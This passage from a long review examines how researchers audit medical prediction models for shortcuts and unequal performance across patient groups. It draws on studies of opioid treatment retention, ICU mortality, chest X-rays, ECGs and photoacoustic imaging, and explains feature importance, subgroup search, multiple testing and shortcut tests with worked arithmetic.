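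- In group A, half the patients are 40 and half are 80. Each year of age really does add 0.1 points.
- In group B, half are 55 and half are 65. The true effect of age is again 0.1 points a year.
- Group C has the same ages as group A, but there age has no effect on the outcome.

| Measure of age's importance | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
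| Permutation importance within the group | 8.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coefficient after retraining on the group | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Age is four times as important in group A as in group B by mean absolute SHAP value, although the model has a single coefficient for age and that coefficient is correct for both groups. Age has the same mean absolute SHAP value in group C as in group A, although the coefficient is wrong for group C. SHAP values can't reveal this error because their calculation doesn't use the outcomes.

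Permuting a feature within a group measures how much the existing model's accuracy in that group depends on the feature. For a linear model and squared error, it equals

2 × model's coefficient × group's true coefficient × variance of the feature in the group.

For group A, the result is 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 400 = 8. This is 16 times as large as in group B because the result still depends on how widely the ages vary. A value of zero can also hide a problem. In group C, shuffling replaces one misleading age with another, so the error stays the same. Replacing every age in group C with the group's average before running the model would lower its mean squared error by 4.

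Retraining on one group shows whether the feature's link with the outcome differs in that group. This is the right comparison for a hospital considering separate models for men and women, but it doesn't describe the model the hospital already has.

SHAP values also depend on the choice of reference patients. If everyone in a group is 80, age can't distinguish between them, but its mean absolute SHAP value is 2 when the reference is the whole population and 0 when the reference patients come from the same group.

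### Race in predictions of opioid treatment

The same arithmetic affects a result in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies models that predict whether patients will drop out of treatment with methadone or similar drugs for opioid addiction. It uses data from 366,825 US outpatient treatment episodes from 2015 to 2019. White patients accounted for 84% of the episodes and Black patients for 16%. The best of the four models, a gradient-boosted ensemble using features recorded at admission, had an AUROC of 0.689.

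Race had relatively high SHAP values, which were mostly positive for Black patients and negative for White patients. The model therefore tended to predict a higher risk of dropping out when a patient's recorded race was Black. The opposite signs follow from this, because SHAP values measure the distance from an average. Suppose 16% of patients are Black, the rest are White, and being recorded as Black instead of White adds one point to the score. Race then gets a SHAP value of +0.84 for each Black patient and −0.16 for each White patient. It looks about five times as important for Black patients, although both values come from the same one-point difference.

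Among patients who did not drop out, the model wrongly predicted dropout for 57% of Black patients and 30% of White patients. When Wang and colleagues retrained it without race, the AUROC was almost the same (0.688), and the gap between the two groups narrowed from 27 to 16 percentage points. They conclude that the model may have used race as a shortcut, and that other features may act as proxies for it.

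The evidence for both conclusions is incomplete. The unchanged AUROC shows that other features can replace race, but not whether the link between race and dropping out would hold at another clinic. It might well not, since Wang and colleagues attribute such differences partly to insurance, transport and the local supply of clinics.

Part of the remaining gap could arise without any proxy. Black patients dropped out in 60% of their episodes and White patients in 53%. A well-calibrated model would therefore give Black patients higher scores on average and put more of them above a fixed threshold, including more of those who stay. The model ranked patients about equally well within each group, with an AUROC of 0.67 for Black patients and 0.69 for White patients. Checking calibration within each group would help to distinguish overestimated risk from a real difference in risk.

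Wang and colleagues also point out that Black patients with false alarms were older and more often unemployed than White patients with false alarms. Of these patients, 30% of the Black patients were over 55, compared with 6% of the White patients. Such a difference would suggest a proxy only if it were larger than the difference between all Black and all White patients in the data.

Wang and colleagues retrained the model with weights that made race and dropping out statistically unrelated in the training data. This shrank the gap to 3 points and barely changed accuracy, which fell from 62.6% to 62.5%. However, the false alarm rate for White patients rose from 30% to 34%.

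### Lactate in patients with a cardiac diagnosis

Permutation importance can differ between groups for reasons that have little to do with the disease. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) looked for cases of predictive multiplicity, where models with similar overall accuracy disagree about a patient. Adu Bonsu trained a random forest and a logistic regression on 39,046 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-IV, then compared how well they predicted death in hospital in 50,650 admissions from MIMIC-IV and eICU.

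AUROC differed by clearly more than a preset minimum in nine of 158 subgroups. Eight of the nine consisted of patients with a cardiac diagnosis, such as men with a cardiac diagnosis or cardiac patients aged 80 and over. These eight subgroups share many of the same patients, so their results are little more than one finding.

Lactate had a permutation importance of 0.0259 in the random forest among cardiac patients, three times its value among other patients (0.0087). The forest may have learned a stronger effect of lactate in cardiac patients, lactate may vary more among them, or doctors may measure it more often. Adu Bonsu filled in missing lactate values with the median. Swapping one filled-in value for another changes nothing, so lactate will appear less important in any group where many patients have no measurement.

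The logistic regression's largest coefficient is for lactate, and it is the same for all patients. Among the tenth of cardiac patients the regression ranked as most at risk, it predicted an average mortality of 25%, but 40% died. The forest predicted 45% for its own top tenth, and 54% died. Both models underestimated mortality, the regression by more. Adu Bonsu does not claim that lactate caused the disagreement, because this analysis was added after the main results and did not isolate lactate's effect.

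The two models also differed more in performance than predictive multiplicity allows. Their overall AUROCs were 0.802 and 0.753, a difference more than twice the tolerance Adu Bonsu had set. Some of the disagreement may therefore arise because the regression is less accurate.

### Separate models for men and women

Andrys-Ölek, Tworek and colleagues (2026), in *A feature-stable and explainable machine learning framework for trustworthy decision-making*, retrained their models for each sex. Their data covered 568 patients with blood in their urine (438 men and 130 women), of whom 201 had bladder cancer. Each patient had 89 features, most of them proteins and other markers in blood or urine. Their main model was their own method, CACTUS, which reduces each feature to "high" or "low" and combines the features in a modified naive Bayes classifier. They also trained several tree ensembles, including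 LightGBM.

They deleted 10%, 20% and 30% of the values at random and retrained the models to see how stable the rankings were. The table shows how many features two top-ten lists share.

| Model | Men and women, full data | Men, full data and 30% deleted | Women, full data and 30% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| LightGBM | 3 | 7 | 6 |

The lists for men and women differ far more from each other than either does from its own version with missing data. Andrys-Ölek and colleagues take this as evidence that bladder cancer markers differ by sex, and they suggest sex-specific screening panels.

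But deleting values leaves the same patients in the data, so it understates how much a ranking would change with different patients. Real values are also rarely missing at random. A better benchmark would be to repeatedly draw 130 men at random and compare their ranking with that of the remaining men. If two groups of men also shared only two or three of their top ten features, the difference between men and women would be little evidence that the rankings depend on sex. The women's ranking looks especially unstable because the features in second to tenth place all have importances between 0.385 and 0.437.

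Only the men's list includes the ratio of free to total PSA, a blood test for prostate disease. Andrys-Ölek and colleagues found no earlier evidence linking PSA to bladder cancer, and they note that prostate problems may confound the results for men. An enlarged prostate can cause blood in the urine, as bladder cancer can. If many of the men without cancer at a clinic have an enlarged prostate, the model could use PSA to identify them. PSA would then be less useful in a clinic with a different mix of patients.

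### Three ways in which reliance on a few features harms a group

Patients are harmed when the model's predictions are worse for their group, not merely because a feature's importance differs between groups. Strong reliance on one feature can make predictions worse for a group in three ways.

**The feature predicts less well in the group.** Wang and colleagues also predicted which patients would stay in treatment for more than 180 days, with age as a key feature. Patients over 55 stayed that long in 50% of episodes, compared with 38% for those aged 25 to 54. But age is much less useful for predicting which of the older patients will stay. Among patients who left earlier, the gradient-boosted model wrongly predicted a long stay for 44% of those over 55 and 11% of those aged 25 to 54. The AUROC was slightly lower among patients over 55 (0.66 compared with 0.68).

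**The feature is missing or measured differently in the group.** Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. A 2020 study by Sjoding and colleagues, cited in *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), found that dangerously low oxygen despite a normal oximeter reading was three times as frequent in Black patients as in White patients. A model that depends mainly on the oximeter would underestimate the risk for patients whose readings are falsely normal. Giving more weight to breathing rate and consciousness could partly correct the error.

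**A shortcut can be more common in one group.** The best evidence comes from chest X-rays. Earlier studies found that models recognised some lung diseases better in one sex than in the other, even when the training data contained equal numbers of men and women. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) traced much of one such gap to chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax (air that has leaked into the space around the lung). A model that recognises the drain detects a condition that doctors have already found and treated.

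Olesen and colleagues looked for shortcuts without choosing candidate features in advance. They automatically grouped images that had similar internal representations in the network, ranked the groups by the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label, and compared the best and worst groups. For pneumothorax, drains were a notable difference between these groups. The network's predicted probability of pneumothorax was consistently higher when a drain was visible, in both sexes and whether or not the patient had the condition.

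In CheXpert, one of the two public datasets they used, about half the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, whether they were men (50.5%) or women (50.2%). Among patients without one, 23.0% of the men and 14.7% of the women had a drain. We can work out how a model that looked only for drains would perform:

- men: 0.5 + (0.505 − 0.230) / 2 = 0.64;
- women: 0.5 + (0.502 − 0.147) / 2 = 0.68.

Such a model would rank women more accurately than men without using any information about sex. In the other dataset, NIH-CXR14, drains were more common among men with a pneumothorax (49.5%) than among women with one (42.8%), which by itself would favour men. The same shortcut can therefore disadvantage different groups in different hospitals.

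In the main test, Olesen and colleagues compared the network's AUROC for men and women in CheXpert. The difference was statistically significant with the natural distribution of drains, but not when they selected test images so that drains were equally common in both sexes. This is good evidence that drains caused a large part of the gap. But the comparison used ten rounds of training, so a small gap could remain undetected. Other illnesses also differed between the best and worst groups of images, and non-experts supplied some of the drain labels.

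According to one sentence in the paper, the worst group of images without a pneumothorax had fewer drains than average, and the worst group with a pneumothorax had more. A drain shortcut should produce the opposite pattern. The sentence is probably a slip, since it conflicts with the finding that drains raised the predicted probability of a pneumothorax.

The evidence on heart-monitor wires is weaker. For atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, Olesen and colleagues looked at 100 images from each of the groups on which the network did best and worst. Among patients without atelectasis, wires were visible in 95% of images from the worst group and 10% from the best. Among patients with it, they were visible in 50% from the worst group and 99% from the best. The network clearly did better when the presence or absence of wires matched the diagnosis. The wires may explain the gap between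 the sexes for atelectasis, but this is still a hypothesis, because the researchers did not compare how common wires were in men and women or repeat the test with balanced images.

### Searching for the patients a model fails

Comparing men with women, or Black patients with White patients, can miss a problem that affects only a narrower group, such as older women with low blood pressure. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, August 2026) describes a method that searches for such groups. Neher and Wolfson call it the unfairness tree, but they stress that the performance differences it finds may or may not be unfair.

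The method grows a decision tree on the model's errors. Suppose women account for 30% of the deaths a model predicts but 40% of the deaths that occur. The 10-percentage-point difference measures how unevenly the model's errors fall on the two sexes. For blood pressure, the method sorts patients from lowest to highest, keeps running totals of their shares of predicted and actual deaths, and records the largest difference between the two totals.

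To test whether a difference could be due to chance, the program randomly reassigns the pairs of predictions and outcomes to patients 500 times and recalculates the difference each time. It then splits the patients on the feature with the strongest evidence, at the cut-off with the largest difference, and repeats the search in both groups. It stops when no feature passes the significance test.

Because the method compares shares, it doesn't detect errors that change every patient's predicted risk by the same proportion, such as underestimating everyone's risk by 10%.

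Neher and Wolfson applied the method to 30,510 heart attack patients from GUSTO-I, an early-1990s trial of clot-dissolving drugs. They used 20% of the patients to fit six models predicting death within 30 days, another 60% to search for subgroups, and the last 20% to check the results. Two of the models used only age and Killip class, which grades heart failure after a heart attack from I (none) to IV (shock). The other four used 17 features.

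The models that used only age and Killip class tended to have larger errors in subgroups, and more subgroups with extreme errors. Their AUROCs were also modestly lower, at 0.778 and 0.780, compared with 0.798 to 0.815 for the richer models, although Neher and Wolfson call the overall performance of all six similar.

The result is also close to inevitable, because a model that leaves out blood pressure must give the same risk to two patients of the same age and Killip class, even if one has a systolic pressure of 85 and the other 140. A search that can split on blood pressure will find the resulting errors. Age and Killip class are sound predictors, so these errors come from using too few features, not from a shortcut.

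Adding features reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. The most detailed regression underestimated risk in a group of 5,013 patients outside the United States who had no earlier cardiovascular disease and whose chest pain took more than an hour to ease. It overestimated risk in a group of 5,993 American patients with milder heart failure and certain infarct locations. Most of the subgroups combined three or more features, so comparing one demographic attribute at a time would have missed them.

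Neher and Wolfson found different subgroups when they searched for differences in the share of deaths the models flagged, or in the share of flagged patients who died, rather than differences in calibration. But age, sex, blood pressure and Killip class appeared repeatedly whichever measure they used.

### Small groups, many tests and new patients

An audit that examines many subgroups will find some differences by chance. If a model worked equally well in all of Adu Bonsu's 158 subgroups, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about eight false findings. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, giving a threshold of 0.03%. Adu Bonsu used a less strict correction that accounts for the overlap between subgroups. No subgroup met all the study's criteria for high priority, before or after the correction.

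Small groups make the problem worse. With 50 patients and five deaths, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.56 to 1. With 500 patients and 50 deaths, it is about 0.72 to 0.88. Standard formulas can also fail in small samples. In Adu Bonsu's simulations, the test found a difference in 61% of groups of 25 patients when none existed, and was reasonably reliable only with about 200 patients.

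A study that finds no difference between groups may have had too few patients to detect one. Adu Bonsu could calculate the required size for 156 subgroups. Only 57 were large enough to detect a meaningful difference, and none of those 57 was defined by three attributes. Neher and Wolfson's method wrongly split the patients in only 4.8% of simulations without a real difference. But with 1,000 patients, it detected a small difference in only 11% of simulations, a moderate one in 36% and a large one in 94%. Even when the difference was large, it identified the responsible combination of features in only 29% of simulations.

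Roy and colleagues tested audits on simulated patients, so they knew the true differences between groups. Whether a gap in error rates reached statistical significance depended less on its absolute size than on how it compared with the smallest gap detectable in the data. For missed cases, the smallest detectable gap depends on how many patients in the smaller group have the disease, which can be a small fraction of the group. A report of no significant gap can therefore mean that the model works equally well for everyone, or only that the group was too small for a gap to be detected.

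Any subgroup that a search finds needs to be checked in new patients, because the search selects subgroups with large errors in the data at hand, and part of that error is usually due to chance. Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, therefore recommend finding subgroups in one part of the data and measuring their performance in another. Neher and Wolfson did this with their last 20% of patients. The errors there agreed well with the original ones, especially for subgroups of at least 50 patients.

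Zhang and colleagues also report a counterexample. They searched for subgroup differences in the AUROC of a lung cancer risk model among 48,909 people in a screening trial. Part of the procedure is random, so they repeated the search 1,000 times, and in 70% of the runs they found no subgroup in which the model did better or worse. However, the method is conservative, and in a simulation with 1,000 patients and four real subgroups, it recovered the correct structure only 3% of the time.

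Agreement within one dataset also doesn't guarantee agreement elsewhere. Adu Bonsu ranked the 158 subgroups by an index that combines the disagreement between the two models with the subgroup's mortality. The correlation between this ranking and the size of the disagreement in a separate set of patients was practically zero (0.03). The index also ranged from 0.03 to 0.39 across 145 hospitals. Some of that variation must be chance, since a hospital needed only 50 patients to be included, but a hospital still can't assume that the subgroups found to be at risk in another hospital are the ones at risk among its own patients.

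## How can one test whether a suspected shortcut carries the prediction?

Developers often suspect a particular shortcut before they audit a model, such as the patient's age or race, the hospital, the machine that recorded the data, or a disease marker that often accompanies the one they want to detect. Testing with metamorphic relations requires editing the suspected feature in the record, and the truncation test requires time stamps. Neither works for the traces a scanner leaves in an X-ray, because no one can reliably edit them out and they have no time stamps of their own. The tests below avoid this problem by leaving the model out, changing the mix of patients, or retraining the model.

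### Predicting the outcome from the suspect alone

The easiest test is to train a separate model to predict the outcome from the suspected shortcut alone, then measure its AUROC on the usual test patients. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the suspected shortcut by itself barely predicts the outcome in these data. A high AUROC means that a shortcut is available, but the audited model may not use it, since this test doesn't involve that model.

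Nyström, Björkelund and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms*. Their neural networks predict a heart attack within 30 days from the electrocardiogram (ECG) of a patient with chest pain. The data covered 44,370 emergency visits to eight Swedish hospitals, and just under 6% ended in a heart attack diagnosis. If a hospital kept one ECG machine in the room for its sickest patients, a network could learn to recognise that machine. To check for this, the researchers trained a random forest to predict heart attacks from the machines' brand, software version, location and cart number. Its AUROC was 0.495, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

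If they used all 12,743 test visits, about 740 of them with heart attacks, chance could move this figure by about 0.02 in either direction. Any link between the recorded machine data and the outcome would therefore be very weak at most. The result doesn't cover anything the hospitals did not record, such as how a nurse placed the electrodes. A suspected shortcut can also improve predictions when combined with other features even if it predicts nothing alone, for example if one machine reads slightly high and a network learns to correct for it.

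This test can't rule out age and sex as shortcuts, because both do predict heart attacks. In the test data, 0.8% of patients under 46 had one, compared with 9.8% of those over 74. Nyström and colleagues first trained their networks to predict age or sex from about 800,000 ECGs of other patients, then retrained them to predict heart attacks. Pre-training on age raised the best network's AUROC from 0.793 to 0.852. They worried that the network might only have learned to infer the patient's age, which the hospital already knew.

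To check, they fitted logistic regressions to the network's prediction and the patient's age and sex. With age and sex supplied directly, the AUROC was 0.814 without pre-training and 0.850 with it, so the gain from pre-training shrank from 0.059 to 0.036. Between half and two thirds of the gain also remained in the other three networks.

In Nyström and colleagues' study, supplying age and sex raised the AUROC of the ordinary network by 0.021 but did not raise that of the pre-trained network, which suggests that the pre-trained network's predictions already contained what age and sex contribute. The researchers conclude that age and sex do not appear to be shortcuts, but their figures show only that inferring age and sex can't account for the whole gain from pre-training.

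### Changing how closely the suspect goes with the outcome

If a model relies on a suspected shortcut, its accuracy should depend on how strongly the shortcut and the outcome are linked in the test data. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. They trained networks to recognise peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the leg arteries, from photoacoustic images of the calf, which are made by sending laser pulses into tissue and recording the resulting sound waves. The suspected shortcut was the imaging device, since the images came from two devices of the same model.

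They measured the link with the phi coefficient, a correlation for two yes-or-no variables:

φ = (N₁d × N₂h − N₂d × N₁h) / √(N₁ × N₂ × Nd × Nh),

where N₁d is the number of diseased people imaged on device 1, N₂h the number of healthy people imaged on device 2, and so on. At φ = 0, the device says nothing about the disease. At φ = 1, all diseased people come from device 1 and all healthy people from device 2, and at φ = −1 it is the other way round.

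No one has to collect a new test set for every value of φ. The developer measures sensitivity (the share of diseased people the model flags) and specificity (the share of healthy people it does not flag) separately on each device, then reweights them. If half the people come from each device and half are diseased, then

sensitivity(φ) = (1 + φ)/2 × sensitivity on device 1 + (1 − φ)/2 × sensitivity on device 2,

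specificity(φ) = (1 − φ)/2 × specificity on device 1 + (1 + φ)/2 × specificity on device 2.

Suppose a hypothetical model flags people from device 2 too readily. Its sensitivity is 50% on device 1 and 90% on device 2, and its specificity is 90% on device 1 and 50% on device 2. Overall sensitivity and specificity are both 80% at φ = −0.5, 70% at φ = 0, and 60% at φ = 0.5. A model with the same sensitivity and specificity on both devices would give a flat line.

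Bender and colleagues had images of 295 people, among whom device and disease were almost uncorrelated (φ was about 0.05). They created correlations from φ = −1 to 1, in steps of 0.25, by choosing which 96 people to include in each training set. At φ = −0.5, for example, 36 of the 48 people with the disease had been imaged with device 2. They tested all the networks on the same 64 people, 16 for each combination of device and disease status.

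The network trained at φ = −0.5 did well only when the test data had the same correlation or a stronger one, and its AUROC fell steadily as the correlation weakened and then reversed. The network trained at φ = 0 performed about equally well at every value. With a perfect correlation in training, the networks classified everyone on one device as diseased and everyone on the other as healthy. Bias was already visible at a correlation of 0.25, when 30 of the 48 diseased people came from one device. In a study with 40 patients, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in eight.

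The device was far easier to recognise than the disease. Networks trained to identify the device had an AUROC of 1.0, even after the researchers corrected the known artefacts, while networks trained to identify the disease reached about 0.77. With several wavelengths of light, the device could be identified from a patch of tissue three millimetres wide with an AUROC of 0.98. Bender and colleagues expect weaker correlations to do less harm where devices leave fainter traces or the disease is easier to see. Their two devices were different versions of the same model, so two identical machines might differ less.

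Olesen and colleagues ran the same test with a single altered correlation when they balanced chest drains in X-rays. The test requires some patients with every combination of the suspected shortcut and the outcome, so it can't detect reliance on the hospital if one hospital supplied all the diseased patients. A sloping line could also come from a feature that accompanies the suspected shortcut, such as age if the patients on one device are older. The test also doesn't show whether the reliance is justified. A mortality model that makes sound use of age would lose accuracy too on a test set in which the young died as often as the old.

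### Holding the suspect constant

To test a suspected shortcut, the developer divides the test patients into strata in which the shortcut has the same value for every patient, for example one stratum per hospital, so it can't help the model rank patients in the same stratum. The developer then calculates the AUROC within each stratum.

*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) applied this to networks that predict a tumour's molecular markers from microscope images of its tissue. These markers tend to occur together. In bowel cancer, for example, mutations in the gene BRAF often accompany microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of copying errors in repetitive DNA, so a network could predict a BRAF mutation by detecting MSI.

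Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 tumours have MSI and half of those 200 have a BRAF mutation, while only 5% of the other 800 do. That makes 140 mutated tumours, of which 100 (71%) have MSI, and 860 unmutated ones, of which 100 (12%) have it. A network that detected MSI perfectly and BRAF not at all would have

AUROC = 0.5 + (0.71 − 0.12) / 2 = 0.80.

The network's AUROC would be 0.5 both among tumours with MSI and among those without it. The network would miss every BRAF mutation in tumours without MSI.

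Dawood and colleagues analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, bowel, lung and womb cancers. According to ecancer, a cancer education charity, the networks' accuracy fell substantially within groups such as high-grade breast cancers or tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI). For certain markers, the networks scored just over 80%, while tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess, scored about 75%. If these scores are AUROCs, grade alone achieves about five sixths of the networks' improvement over guessing. In the University of Warwick's announcement of the study, the researchers advise against replacing molecular tests with these tools until evaluation standards improve.

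The link between BRAF and MSI is biological, so "proxy" may be a better word than "shortcut", as it was for the hormone receptors in Borges's breast cancer model. But a proxy isn't enough when treatment depends on the BRAF mutation itself.

A model's AUROC may be lower within a stratum even if the model does not rely on the suspected feature. High-grade tumours, for example, resemble one another more than tumours in general do, so a network that detected only the real effects of a mutation might still rank them less accurately. It is fairer to compare the model with a second one, trained on data in which the suspected feature and the outcome are unrelated and tested in the same stratum. Small strata also make the AUROC uncertain, and the suspected feature still varies within broad ones, as age does by almost twenty years in a band from 60 to 79.

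### Why encoding an attribute does not prove using it

Networks trained to find disease in X-rays also contain information about the patient's age, sex and race. Researchers show this by freezing the network, taking the numbers from its last layer before the output, and training a simple model, called a probe, to predict one of these attributes from them. If the probe succeeds, the network encodes the attribute, but its disease prediction may not depend on that attribute.

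Suppose the last layer before the output holds two numbers, one that tracks fluid around the lungs and one that tracks the curvature of the spine, which increases with age. A probe can estimate age from the second number. But if the output layer multiplies that number by zero, the curvature does not affect the predicted risk. Some encoding of age is also unavoidable, because when a disease is more common in old people, any accurate prediction of it is a clue to age.

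*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) provides direct evidence that networks can encode age about equally well but differ greatly in how unequally they treat patients of different ages. The researchers trained networks to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and used probes to estimate the patients' ages. Some networks learned from data in which patients with effusion were much older than those without it, and others from data in which the two groups had similar ages. Among networks whose probes were off by 8.5 to 9.5 years on average, error rates changed by about 47% per decade of age in those trained on the data with the large age difference and by 1.6% in those trained on the data with similar ages.

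### Shortcut testing: altering how much the network encodes

Since the amount of encoding is uninformative on its own, Brown and colleagues change it and check whether fairness changes too. They call the method ShorT, for shortcut testing. Their network has one shared part that extracts features from the X-ray and two output heads, one for the disease and one for age. The test then has four steps:

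1. During training, multiply the age head's corrections to the shared part by a scaling factor. A positive factor makes the shared features more informative about age, a negative one makes them less informative, and zero gives the ordinary disease model.
2. Train networks with 25 different factors and five random seeds each, 125 in all.
3. Probe each network for age, and measure how much its sensitivity and false positive rate change with age. Leave out networks with an AUROC below 0.8.
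4. Calculate the rank correlation between the probe's error and the unfairness.

If the networks use age as a shortcut, those that encode it less should be fairer. A larger probe error means a network encodes age less, so a shortcut appears as a negative correlation between probe error and unfairness.

Brown and colleagues checked the method by removing some training images to strengthen or weaken the link between age and effusion. They also applied it to acne in photographs of skin conditions.

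| Training data | Average age gap between patients with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced | about 0 | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The results for effusion follow the planted bias closely. The biased data also produced the highest average AUROC, 0.901 compared with 0.882 for the original data, so a developer choosing by AUROC would have picked the least fair networks. Balancing the ages made the networks fairer without lowering AUROC below that of the original data (0.883).

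The acne result is less clear. Patients with acne were far younger than the others, the networks encoded age strongly, and the networks' error rates differed by up to 53% per decade of age. Brown and colleagues found that age encoding had no systematic effect on this inequality. They conclude that it has a cause other than a shortcut, perhaps a difference in how acne looks in older people. But the acne correlation of −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that they treat as evidence of a shortcut for effusion. The two correlations fall on opposite sides of the usual significance threshold, which is weak evidence that they differ.

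Their definition of "shortcut" also differs from the causal one. They mean an effect of the attribute that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. Age could meet that definition even if its link with effusion were the same in every hospital.

ShorT can show whether a shortcut is present in a training set-up, but not how large its effect is. It fails unless the scaling factor changes the encoding over a wide range. Suppressing age can also damage other features. On the original effusion data, networks that encoded less age were slightly fairer but less accurate overall, so some of the gain in fairness might come from the general loss of accuracy.

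### Comparing attribution maps when people cannot see the cue

A radiologist can recognise a watermark or a chest drain, but usually can't tell which features of a brain scan a network uses to infer a patient's sex. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, look for such features by comparing which parts of the image three networks rely on: the disease network under audit, a network that predicts the suspected shortcut (here, the patient's sex), and a baseline that predicts the disease after training on data balanced by sex.

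The OSCAR method makes an attribution map of every test image for each network, showing how much each part of the image contributed to the prediction. It divides the maps into regions, ranks the regions in each image by importance, and takes each region's median rank over all images to produce one ranking per network. It then removes whatever the baseline's ranking can explain from the rankings of the audited network and the sex-prediction network, and correlates what remains. If this partial correlation is high, the audited network differs from the baseline in the same regions that matter for predicting sex.

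Achara and colleagues tried OSCAR on X-rays in which sex and pleural effusion were almost interchangeable. Of 10,000 training images, 4,975 showed women with effusion, 4,975 showed men without it, and only 50 showed the other two combinations. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and the regions. It fell towards zero, as it should, when they added more images of the two rare combinations. For Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, the partial correlation was 0.89.

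A probe predicted sex about equally well from one of the heavily biased X-ray networks (AUROC 0.924) and from its balanced counterpart (0.909), so it would not have revealed the difference between them.

Clark and colleagues found that attribution methods highlight a conspicuous mark whether or not a network relies on it. The baseline makes OSCAR less vulnerable to this problem, because such a mark should rank high for all three networks and the comparison should largely remove it. However, two networks can use the same region for different reasons, since breast tissue and fluid, for example, can appear in the same part of an X-ray. The significance test also shuffles the regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring regions tend to get similar scores, so its p-values are probably too small.

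The maps are also more useful for some images than for others. On photographs of faces, where gender had served as a proxy for hair colour, reducing the weight of the suspicious regions raised one network's accuracy in its worst group from 21% to 75%. On the X-rays, the same repair raised worst-group accuracy from 26% to 30% in one network and lowered it from 35% to 33% in another. Achara and colleagues suggest that the traces of sex are spread across the whole chest. OSCAR also requires a balanced training set for the baseline, and a developer who has one could use the model trained on it instead.

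### Do demographic shortcuts cause unequal error rates?

Researchers disagree about how much demographic shortcuts matter in medical images. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made an influential case for concern in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from one hospital, varying the disease, the demographic attribute, the training method and its settings. They tested whether age, sex and race could be predicted from the networks' internal features, and compared how often each network missed disease in different groups. Miss rates differed by up to 30 percentage points between age groups.

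*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) describes demographic encoding as a possible shortcut that leads to unfair predictions. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly also had larger fairness gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in networks that identify healthy X-rays, 0.71 for race in networks that detect effusion, and 0.59 for sex in networks that detect a pneumothorax. Methods that remove demographic information or rebalance the groups closed much of the gap with little loss of AUROC.

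The repairs did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured how closely the networks' fairness at the original hospital correlated with their fairness elsewhere, for each of 16 combinations of disease and attribute. The correlation was 0.98 for effusion and age, but it was positive but weak in three combinations and negative in five others. Networks that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals.

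In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models, one for each combination of nine publicly available image networks and 13 findings, such as pneumonia or a fracture. Each model used one decision threshold for all patients, set to detect 80% of cases. They compared racial groups within each of two American hospitals.

| Racial differences within a hospital | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
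|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant difference in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant difference in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in false positive rate | 12 points | 6 points |

The models therefore ranked patients about equally well within each racial group, as far as the test could detect, but made different numbers of errors at the shared threshold. An invented example shows how this can happen. In group A, patients without the finding have an average score of 40 and patients with it an average of 55. In group B, every score is five points higher. In both groups, the standard deviation is 10 among patients with the finding and among those without it, so the AUROC is 0.86. At a threshold of 50, the model flags 16% of patients without the finding and 69% of those with it in group A, compared with 31% and 84% in group B. Raising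 the threshold to 55 for group B would remove the difference.

The real models showed a similar pattern. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, they typically wrongly flagged 13% of X-rays without the finding from Hispanic patients and 28% of those from White patients. They also detected 50% of the real findings in Hispanic patients, compared with 70% in White patients. A lower false positive rate in one group therefore does not show that a model works better for that group. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers examine each group's threshold before retraining a model.

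The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because a demographic shortcut can produce the shift in the example. If a network infers that a patient belongs to group B and adds five points for that reason, the AUROC within each group stays the same. Equal AUROCs therefore don't rule out a shortcut. A shift doesn't prove one either, since the disease may be more common in that group.

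Lotfinia and colleagues did not measure how strongly their models encoded race or change the encoding, so they could not test whether it caused the racial gaps. They varied how the image networks were pre-trained. The median racial difference in false positive rate was 9 to 10 percentage points whether the network was pre-trained on ordinary data, pre-trained on racially balanced data, or left with random starting weights. This is good evidence against pre-training as the main cause. But in every case, a simple classifier on top of the network was trained on real hospital data and could have learned a link between race and disease from it.

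The evidence from Yang, Zhang and colleagues also has a gap, because a correlation across networks does not show that encoding causes unfairness. A third factor, such as the length of training, could increase both. Brown and colleagues come closer to showing causation because they deliberately altered the encoding. Among their networks for detecting an enlarged heart in X-rays, those that encoded race more strongly were less fair (correlation 0.469), and some of the fairer networks were as accurate as the original. Their measure of fairness also depends on error rates at a threshold, so this result does not conflict with the AUROC result.

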